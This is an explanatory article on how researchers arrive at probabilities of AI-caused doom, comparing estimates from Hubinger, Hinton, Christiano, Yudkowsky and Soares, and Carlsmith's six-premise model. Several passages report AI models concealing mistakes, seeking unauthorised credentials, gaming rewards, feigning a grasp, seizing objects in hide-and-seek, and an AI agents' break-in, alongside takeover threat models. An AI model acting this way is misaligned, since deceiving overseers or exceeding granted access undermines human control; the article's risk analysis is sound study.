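# How AI safety researchers estimate the probability of doom, and why others defer to the estimates

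## What a probability of doom is and who states one

A probability of doom, usually written p(doom), is the chance a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent disaster. People who work on AI safety have exchanged these estimates for years, and others rely on them when choosing a career, deciding where to donate or arguing for a law. There is no agreed method for calculating one. Each estimate is one person's judgement, and two people who both say "10%" may well be judging different events over different periods.

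The phrase reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted the two posts separately, along with a third from their colleague Samuel Marks, who gave no number.

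The 10% estimate is Hubinger's. Coxon's warning gave a date but no percentage, and the remarks from his later interviews that International Business Times quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* are also about timing. Several outlets conflated the two posts. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, says Coxon is convinced of a 10% chance within ten years, and 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider, also attributes the "more than 10%" to him. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits Hubinger in the article but Coxon in the headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, credits Hubinger but changes his deadline to 2030. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reports both the source and the deadline correctly.

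If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so the mistaken "10% by 2030" more than doubles the claimed risk by that date.

Hubinger was talking about future AI. In a follow-up that appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he called the risk from present models low. He worries that AI systems could build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable humans.

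The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the phrase, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with spreading it. For more than a decade it remained insiders' shorthand, used half-jokingly. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that spring with a public warning. By December the New York Times was writing about a "morbid new statistic" in Silicon Valley. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

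Some people who fear AI dislike the habit of quoting a p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains about people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties". By the page's reasoning, even a 5% chance of doom would justify shutting down the whole field immediately.

### What the percentage means

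The percentage is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The usual way to measure one is with a bet. For example, a ticket might pay £100 if it rains tomorrow. Someone who would buy it for anything under £10 and sell it for anything over £10 has a credence of 0.1 in rain. A ticket on extinction would be worthless because nobody would be around to collect, so an urn with nine white balls and one black one makes a better comparison. A person with a credence of 10% in extinction by 2036 thinks it is exactly as likely as drawing the black ball without looking. Hubinger thinks it is more likely than that, but did not say how much more.

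Credences can be good or bad even though they are personal. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 10% happen about one time in ten, and the events she gives 70% happen about seven times in ten. A scoring rule grades her forecasts against what happened. The most common is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

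Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and one of them happens. If each forecast is scored by its squared error, where lower is better, she gets $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for each of the nine events that didn't happen and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the one that did, an average of 0.090. A forecaster who said 1% every time would average 0.098, and one who said 50% would average 0.25. More generally, if events of some kind happen with frequency $q$ and a forecaster gives each a probability $p$, her expected score $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$ is lowest when $p=q$, so she expects to score best by stating the probability she believes. But because 0.090 and 0.098 are so close, it takes many events to tell an accurate forecast of 10% from an inaccurate 1%.

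Extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked against a run of events. If humanity is alive in September 2036, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01, one who said 1% scores 0.0001, and one who said 0% scores a perfect 0. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Scoring them only when people survive would therefore always favour the lowest number, whatever the risk had been. The economist Tim Harford makes a similar point in a *Financial Times* column of September 2026. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford writes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is about the death of all humans.

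The first half of Tetlock's advice still applies, though. A speaker can say which event she means and by when, and most do not.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers only extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* This lets him calculate expected lives saved by multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of people alive. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The same calculation would not work if "doom" also included futures in which everyone survives but machines make the decisions.

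Many people who state a probability of doom include outcomes other than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime. It defines catastrophic risks as less severe threats that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and leave recovery possible. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of a similar event, the death of at least 10% of humanity.

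Extinction counts both as an "existential catastrophe" and as an event in which "at least 10% of people die", so someone whose estimates are consistent cannot give it a higher probability than either of these broader events. The two broader events overlap only partly. For example, an engineered plague could kill a billion people and leave the rest to rebuild, while humanity could permanently lose control without anyone dying.

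The gaps between the figures can be very large. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer science professor who also works on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory gives 25% to extinction and 85% to permanent human disempowerment, both by 2100. A newspaper could report either number as the researcher's p(doom). Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* reports that the figures for AI experts in a 2022 tournament were 3% for extinction by 2100 and 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave about 20% to an AI takeover and about 46% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, in the same column as people who mean extinction.

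Different deadlines make estimates just as hard to compare. Someone who thinks AI brings a steady 1% risk of extinction every year can truthfully say "about 10%", meaning over a decade, or "about 63%", meaning over a century. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20% within three decades. In a BBC interview on 9 September 2026, which NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports, the interviewer asked him about a chance above 10%, potentially within a decade, and he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". The percentages are similar, but at a constant yearly risk, 10–20% over thirty years is only about 3.5–7% over ten, so 10% within a decade is considerably higher than his earlier estimate.

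The assumption of constant risk is crude, since nearly everyone in this debate expects the danger to arrive with particular systems rather than be spread evenly over time. Hinton has also revised his estimate of when it will arrive. In the same BBC interview, 凤凰网 reports, he said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

Then there are conditions. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence. To turn such a figure into an unconditional one, a reader needs Irving's chance that somebody does:

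$$P(\text{doom}) = P(S)\,P(\text{doom}\mid S) + P(\text{no } S)\,P(\text{doom}\mid \text{no } S)$$

Here $S$ is the creation of superintelligence by some date. Suppose two people both put the probability of doom given $S$ at 50%. One gives $S$ a 40% chance and sees no danger from AI without it, so their unconditional probability of doom is 20%. The other is sure of $S$, so theirs is 50%. Their unconditional estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

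When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he made both a conditional and an unconditional claim, in words rather than numbers. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens "most people could die". Unconditionally, he sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor quoted that last remark in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), whose headline about extinction overstates what he said.

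Some figures stated without conditions still depend on what people will do. Soares, now MIRI's president, puts the probability of extinction within ten years at more than 50%, Mint reports in *‘I don't save for retirement now’*. He also thinks people could prevent it by limiting the scaling up of AI, so his figure is partly a forecast that they will not.

### Eight statements side by side

Lists of p(doom) figures are easy to find, but their compilers tend to caution readers about comparing the figures. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a note that conditions, horizons and definitions of "doom" vary, so readers should compare the figures with caution. The table below includes those details and marks them as undefined where the quoted statement omits them. The rows for Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun draw on Scribner (2026), who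 collected such statements in *Here's how AI could kill us all* the day after Coxon's post.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Date and first-hand source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | 8 September 2026, post on X, in CBS News |
| Samuel Marks, scalable-oversight lead, Anthropic | none | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "could" be the next few years | 8 September 2026, public post, in Axios |
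| Nate Soares, president, MIRI | over 50% | human extinction | ten years | undated podcast with Nicholas Thompson, in Mint |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | none ("meaningful risk") | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "the very near term" | September 2026, statement on joining OpenAI's board, in Semafor |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | undefined | undefined | undated video, in Scribner |
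| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade, from the interviewer's question | 9 September 2026, BBC interview, in NDTV |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | undefined | 2025, remark to Axios, in Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder, AMI Labs | none | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | undefined | April 2026, post on X, in Scribner |

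Only Hubinger, Soares and Hinton give a number for a specific event by a specific deadline, and Hinton was answering someone else's wording. Hubinger and Soares each give only a lower bound. Amodei's 25% probably matters most for policy because of his job, but it refers to the vaguest outcome in the table. LeCun compares the risk from AI with the risk of nuclear war without saying how large that is, so a reader who thinks nuclear war is likely could accept his remark and still be badly frightened of AI. Averaging the column would be meaningless because the entries don't measure the same thing.

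### Whose numbers

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Gowers, by contrast, mentions circles in which a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. Most of the numbers that people compare come from four groups.

Alignment researchers, such as Hubinger, Marks and Christiano, work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. They have usually thought longest about how AI could go wrong, but few people take up this work without already believing the danger is real, which partly explains the high estimates among them.

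Machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, are a much larger group, and most have no special interest in catastrophe. Hinton and LeCun both belong to this group, which gives some idea of how widely its members' estimates vary. Surveys reach thousands of them, and Grey and Segerie cite a mean of 14.4% from one in 2023.

Superforecasters are people with a top record in scored forecasting tournaments. They are the only group selected for measured forecasting skill. The questions that earned them the title mostly resolved within a year or two and rarely involved AI, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to estimating the risk of extinction by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, they gave lower estimates of that risk than the AI experts did.

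The last group is the public. Pollsters and tournament organisers question ordinary people, who have neither technical knowledge nor a forecasting record, mainly as a point of comparison. The other groups now address their numbers to the public, and Axios describes how differently people outside the laboratories interpret them: inside one, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

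## What researchers say about how they reached their numbers

After Coxon's post, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asked where people at OpenAI and Anthropic were getting their probabilities, and speculated that they came from something like a late-night conversation in a dormitory. Several of the best-known people in the debate have publicly described how they reached theirs. A full account has three parts: the reasons for thinking AI dangerous, the step from those reasons to a percentage, and any adjustment for what other people think. Most speakers say much more about the first part than about the other two.

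A person's independent impression is the probability she reaches from the arguments alone, and her all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe. Adjusting for others' beliefs can affect her estimate more than the arguments do. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, asks listeners to work out their independent impression before they worry about their all-things-considered view. People who state a p(doom) rarely say which of the two they are giving.

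### Hinton's two numbers

In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave two estimates of the existential threat from AI. His own was above 50%, but he said he didn't go around saying so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10–20%. Yudkowsky and Soares quote only the higher figure on their website for *If Anyone Builds It*, while the press almost always uses the lower one.

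Hinton did not explain how he combined the opinions. Suppose his own estimate was 50%, his colleagues' estimates averaged 5%, and he took a weighted average. To reach 15%, he would have to give his colleagues' estimates a weight of about 78%. If he did anything like this, the number that newspapers attribute to Hinton mostly reflects his colleagues' opinions, and a reader who averages it with their estimates counts them twice.

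Hinton's stated number has changed as well. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). Later that year he said about 10%. In April 2025 he told CBS that the probability of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that he then gave 10–20% and called it a "wild guess".

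Hinton compares AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. He told the BBC in September 2026 that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, and that such beings could design viruses or cause chaos just by talking to people. These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they don't lead to any particular percentage. Someone could accept the tiger comparison and estimate the risk at 3% or 60%. NDTV reports that in the same interview Hinton called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

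He has given the same 10–20% estimate for different events. In April 2025 it was the chance that AI takes over. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, it was the chance of catastrophic harm, and he described the figure as more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. In October it was the chance of human extinction in the coming decades. The figure for extinction should be the lowest of the three unless he had become more worried over that time. He may have, because he regards the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July as a stark warning. The outlets may also have paraphrased him loosely.

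Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said of the figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton largely concedes this. In an interview with the Guardian, relayed by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was not making a prediction, only trying to get across that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He also replied that nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. That objection applies equally to Huang's own figure, a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030.

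### Christiano's several dooms

Paul Christiano has published a much more detailed set of numbers. Futurism reported that he told the Bankless podcast in spring 2023 that there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and perhaps up to a 50/50 chance of doom overall. Listeners misread the figures, so he wrote a post called "My views on 'doom'" that gives a separate probability for each thing people might mean by the word. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* includes the full breakdown, in which "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

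| Event | Probability | How Christiano divides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia |

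The 46% includes the 20%, so the other 26 percentage points are his chance that humanity ruins its future but most people are still alive. His chance of extinction would be lower than 20%, because by "most humans" he means more than half.

Christiano says little in the post about why he chose these numbers. He gave more of his reasoning in an earlier conversation, which Rohin Shah summarised in *Why AI risk might be solved*. He argued that there cannot be many things that each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because together they would leave almost nothing. (Twenty-two of them would leave $0.9^{22}$, or just under a tenth.) So before looking at the details, one should think any particular thing is unlikely to be that dangerous. With AI in particular, people will obviously try to build systems that do what they want. Christiano starts from this optimistic position and then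 considers the arguments for doom.

This is a sensible way to begin, but the first step limits only how many such dangers there are, and a person who accepts it can still think that AI is one of the few. The estimate then depends largely on the arguments for doom. In replies under the 2023 post, Christiano describes these arguments as unresolved. He writes that it is unclear whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people training them, or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly will also be honest about hard ones. He says he has very little idea how real a problem takeover will be, and little sympathy for people who are confident in either direction.

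This reasoning doesn't establish that the first number in the table should be 15% rather than 8% or 26%, and Christiano doesn't claim it does. He calls his numbers best guesses and says he has no calibrated model that produces them. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and he asks readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". Moving from 50% to 66% or 33% roughly doubles or halves the odds. The same changes to his 15% would give about 26% or 8%. He adds that the 15% is the only one of the guesses related to his day job, that he wouldn't recommend deferring to it, and that he would recommend deferring to the others even less.

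Another commenter wrote down a set of estimates, noticed that many were close to Christiano's, and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probability estimates are in this area. The caution is useful because readers could easily mistake similar guesses for confirmation.

Christiano's caveats are unusually long, but other researchers quoted in If Anyone Builds It hedge in much the same way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the same company, gave 20% "off the top of my head". When an interviewer guessed more than 10% and less than 90%, Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he would probably give the same range. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from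 about 20% two years before. He gives no reason in the quoted remark for this sixteenfold change in the odds.

### The argument behind near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current methods, everyone will die.

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can look at the weights and read off what the system is trying to do.
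2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals persistently, because such tasks require persistence.
3. The goals will not be the ones the developers wanted. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same good behaviour until circumstances change.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, and to get rid of people who might stop it.
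5. It would win, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake and try again.

Some evidence supports the second and third steps. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, sees a clear trend towards AI systems acting more autonomously. He also thinks goal misgeneralisation is very common. This happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, he says it is unclear how this will develop in more powerful systems. He knew of no case at a very high level of abstraction, such as a system taking over the world to make a cup of coffee, but he would not have expected one because the systems he was discussing could not reason at that level.

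More recent systems have come somewhat closer. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases of models concealing mistakes and seeking credentials they weren't authorized to use. These cases are evidence that developers don't fully control what their systems pursue, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want everyone dead. The last two steps rest almost entirely on reasoning about a machine nobody has built. Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven.

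Yudkowsky and Soares are confident because they think each step in their argument is hard to escape and people have no good plan for any of them. They do not give each step a probability and multiply, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did for a similar argument. A LessWrong commenter with a similar outlook, replying to Christiano, put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 95% if governments do nothing effective, and called this "basically overdetermined". Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tries to avoid one. So the two disagreed widely about the danger itself, before either considered how people might respond to it.

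Yudkowsky's unconditional number is harder to establish. In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* that it "seems" to be above 90%. Hinton once attributed 99.999% to him, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject on their website as an "insane degree of confidence". A 99.999% probability of doom would leave humanity one chance in 100,000 of avoiding it, compared with one in ten at 90%.

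Their blunt tone is not a reliable guide to their estimate either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they believe what they write, but MIRI also thinks that the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to an unambiguous one. Unlike Hinton, they do not appear to lower their estimate to account for colleagues who disagree.

### Gowers and the reasons that don't settle it

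Timothy Gowers came to the subject as an outsider. In his October 2026 essay, he says climate change had always been his "anxiety of choice", but he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI. He treated their disagreement as a reason to read more rather than simply adopting their figure. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced that he was moving into AI safety straight after receiving a Fields Medal, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be.

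He describes the debate in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to anyone who starts thinking about the subject, the next contains the standard replies, the one above that contains replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which he mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and he thinks this is probably because he offered little beyond the bottom layer. He has since read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he expected. Even so, he says at the start of the essay that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position.

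He could join the panel without settling on a p(doom), because his estimate of expected lives saved is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 50%. The estimate depends on how much mathematicians can lower the risk, and that amount is also a guess.

Gowers also acknowledges influences unrelated to the arguments. For a while he avoided thinking about extinction because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he didn't want. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out for himself, and he assumes that even his own thoughts are standard.

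Other people may be subject to the same influences without mentioning them. Hinton cites the tiger cub and Christiano cites open questions about deception, but listeners can't tell whether these reasons produced their numbers or only support them. A researcher could pick up "10 or 20%" from colleagues, find it comfortable, and later sincerely give good arguments for it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses influenced by people's desires, and that for some speakers they may partly be marketing. In 2010, Tim Tyler complained that an organisation seeking donations to save the world is a poor source for a p(doom). Wishes can also bias people towards complacency, as Gowers's did.

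The spread of the numbers is another reason for doubt. Scott Alexander's 2023 list of people concerned about AI runs from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, through the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, to Yudkowsky at the high end. These people had access to much the same arguments. They may have weighed them very differently or started from different assumptions about how the world usually goes, but their accounts cannot show which. To find out, someone would have to vary the arguments people hear and see whether their estimates change.

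### Whether the number is worth asking for

Yudkowsky and Soares think a single p(doom) is the wrong thing to ask for, and call it "defeatist". They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Suppose two people both say 60%. The first thinks an international treaty to halt the most dangerous research would make no difference. The second thinks the risk would be 20% with a treaty and 70% without one, and gives the treaty a one-in-five chance, which also comes to 60%. Only the second person has a reason to pursue a treaty, since they think it would cut the risk by 50 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if everyone assumes the pessimists are all like the first person, nobody will bother with the treaty and the prediction could become self-fulfilling.

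Some critics go further and say it makes no sense to give a probability to something that depends on one's own actions. This seems too strong, since a man typing alone in a room can judge that there is almost no chance he will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, even though it is entirely up to him. Besides, hardly anyone can change the chance of extinction by more than a tiny amount, so for most people the estimate barely depends on what they do.

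Governments, the heads of AI companies, and large numbers of people acting together can change the probability of doom a good deal. Christiano, for example, put the chance that human-built AI takes over at 15% given the efforts he expected people to make, and at about 50% if they made none. A legislator deciding whether to support those efforts needs both figures, but researchers are usually asked only for the first.

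Tim Harford doubts that a more accurate number would help much. He retells a story about strategic planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they had not thought seriously about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

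Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, regularly asks his guests for their p(doom). He accepts that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests reject that range. Some dispute whether the question makes sense, and others give figures like 0.1%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much easier to understand once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%, because their disagreement about policy seemed to follow from those estimates.

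There is also a social reason to ask for a number. Many safety researchers are cheerful and spend their time on technical details, so an acquaintance could easily conclude that they are optimistic. If she asks how large the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for a number is sometimes the only way to find out that a researcher expects to be killed by AI. The critics suggest asking people how worried they are instead, but the answers would again be vague.

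Shapira says the answer may provide only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. That is roughly right for his guests. If a third of them fall outside the 10–90% range, learning whether a guest is inside or outside it provides about 0.92 bits. That is enough to tell Tegmark from Ball, but not to distinguish Christiano's 22% for a takeover from his 46% for a ruined future, or someone who thinks a treaty would work from someone who thinks it would be useless.

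## Estimates built step by step from an argument

Hinton and Christiano each give reasons and then a number, and nobody else can see how one led to the other. The link is easier to check if the author writes the argument as a chain of steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold, and multiplies:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times\cdots$$

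In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith used a six-step argument to estimate a chance of about 5% that people will permanently lose control to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The estimate doesn't cover other catastrophes, such as those in which AI obeys the wrong people, so his full p(doom) would be higher.

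### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have a model of the world accurate enough to represent how power over people would help those plans succeed. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, isn't one, because it models only the board.

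| Short name | Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
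| High-impact failures | Some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Outside figures support only the timelines premise. Carlsmith cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolates from the human brain and from trends in machine learning and gives a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. He also cites a public forecasting site and a survey of AI researchers, whose answers changed a lot with the wording of the questions. This evidence is compatible with a wide range of figures besides 65%, though Carlsmith thinks one below 10% would be "weirdly confident".

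Carlsmith's main argument on incentives is that planning is useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their results, and a machine that can't do this can't take over the job. Training might also produce planners unintentionally. On the other hand, a set of narrow tools might do the same work, and people have been bad at predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task that humans do. Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that he is wrong about this, though he could have left 10% or 40% on the same evidence.

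Alignment difficulty has the most experimental evidence. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to earn the reward without doing what they want. In one boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course drove in circles hitting the same ones. When people trained a robot hand by watching it, the hand learned to only appear to grasp an object. Even a perfect reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit. Power-seeking has also appeared on a small scale. When OpenAI had programs play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps, although they earned nothing for touching them.

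These examples show that the problem is real, but the premise is narrower. A system that would seek power in some imaginable situation may never encounter that situation, and its developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it. Carlsmith is unsure how well such measures will work and gives the premise a probability of 40%. Two later reviewers of his work gave it 15% and 75%, and the boat and maze examples are not enough to judge which estimate is closer.

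He counts a failure as high-impact if it costs at least about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. Many companies and governments will be able to build these systems, they will compete, and a few careless ones could be enough to cause such a failure. Lawsuits and regulation could help prevent one, as could what he calls warning shots, meaning bad behaviour by weaker systems that people notice and can still stop. If the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts as a warning shot, it is a reason to raise the estimate, because it suggests that alignment is difficult, but also a reason to lower it, because it gives people a chance to act before something worse happens.

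No past case can be used to estimate the probability of disempowerment. Carlsmith considers what an AI system would need (money, computing power, factories, human helpers) and what people would have on their side, including other AI systems that still obey them. He notes that countries have held back from human cloning. But he thinks a world with a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI would already be in serious trouble, and he puts the probability of disempowerment in that world at 40%. On the last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, he writes, "I haven't thought about this one very much." This is partly a question about ethics, since someone who expects AI systems to create a good future might disagree.

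### How easily the total moves

The six figures multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise.

Small differences in the probabilities given to each step can change the total a lot. A person might call a step "likely" at either 60% or 90%, but six steps at 60% give a total of 4.7%, while six at 90% give 53%. Lowering Carlsmith's probability for every premise but the last by ten percentage points would have made his total 1.8%, and raising them by ten points would have made it 12%. When he put in his own low and high values, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, which makes it about as unstable as Christiano's guesses.

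Carlsmith says he also "hazily" worked doubts from outside the argument into the six numbers. Most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who are already worried about it, and he is generally suspicious of such specific stories about the future. Like Hinton's 10–20%, then, the six numbers are not pure independent impressions.

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reason for the increase and did not update the premise probabilities behind his original 5%. He could have reached 10% by raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 78%, or by raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 56%. Anyone who wanted to dispute the new estimate would need to know which premises he had changed, because evidence about how AI systems behave bears on alignment difficulty, while evidence about how governments respond bears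 more on disempowerment.

### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy invited a dozen people to review the work and give their own probabilities. In its form for them, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the foundation explained that it wanted only a loose sense of their views, because even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible". Most of the reviewers were philosophers or people who already worked on risks from AI, so their answers are not a survey of expert opinion.

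The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. Half the reviewers gave 2% or less, and a third gave 12% or more. One reader commented under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had "guffawed" at Thorstad's figure. Another replied, correctly, that there is nothing wrong in principle with a very low credence. Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been about 0.7%.

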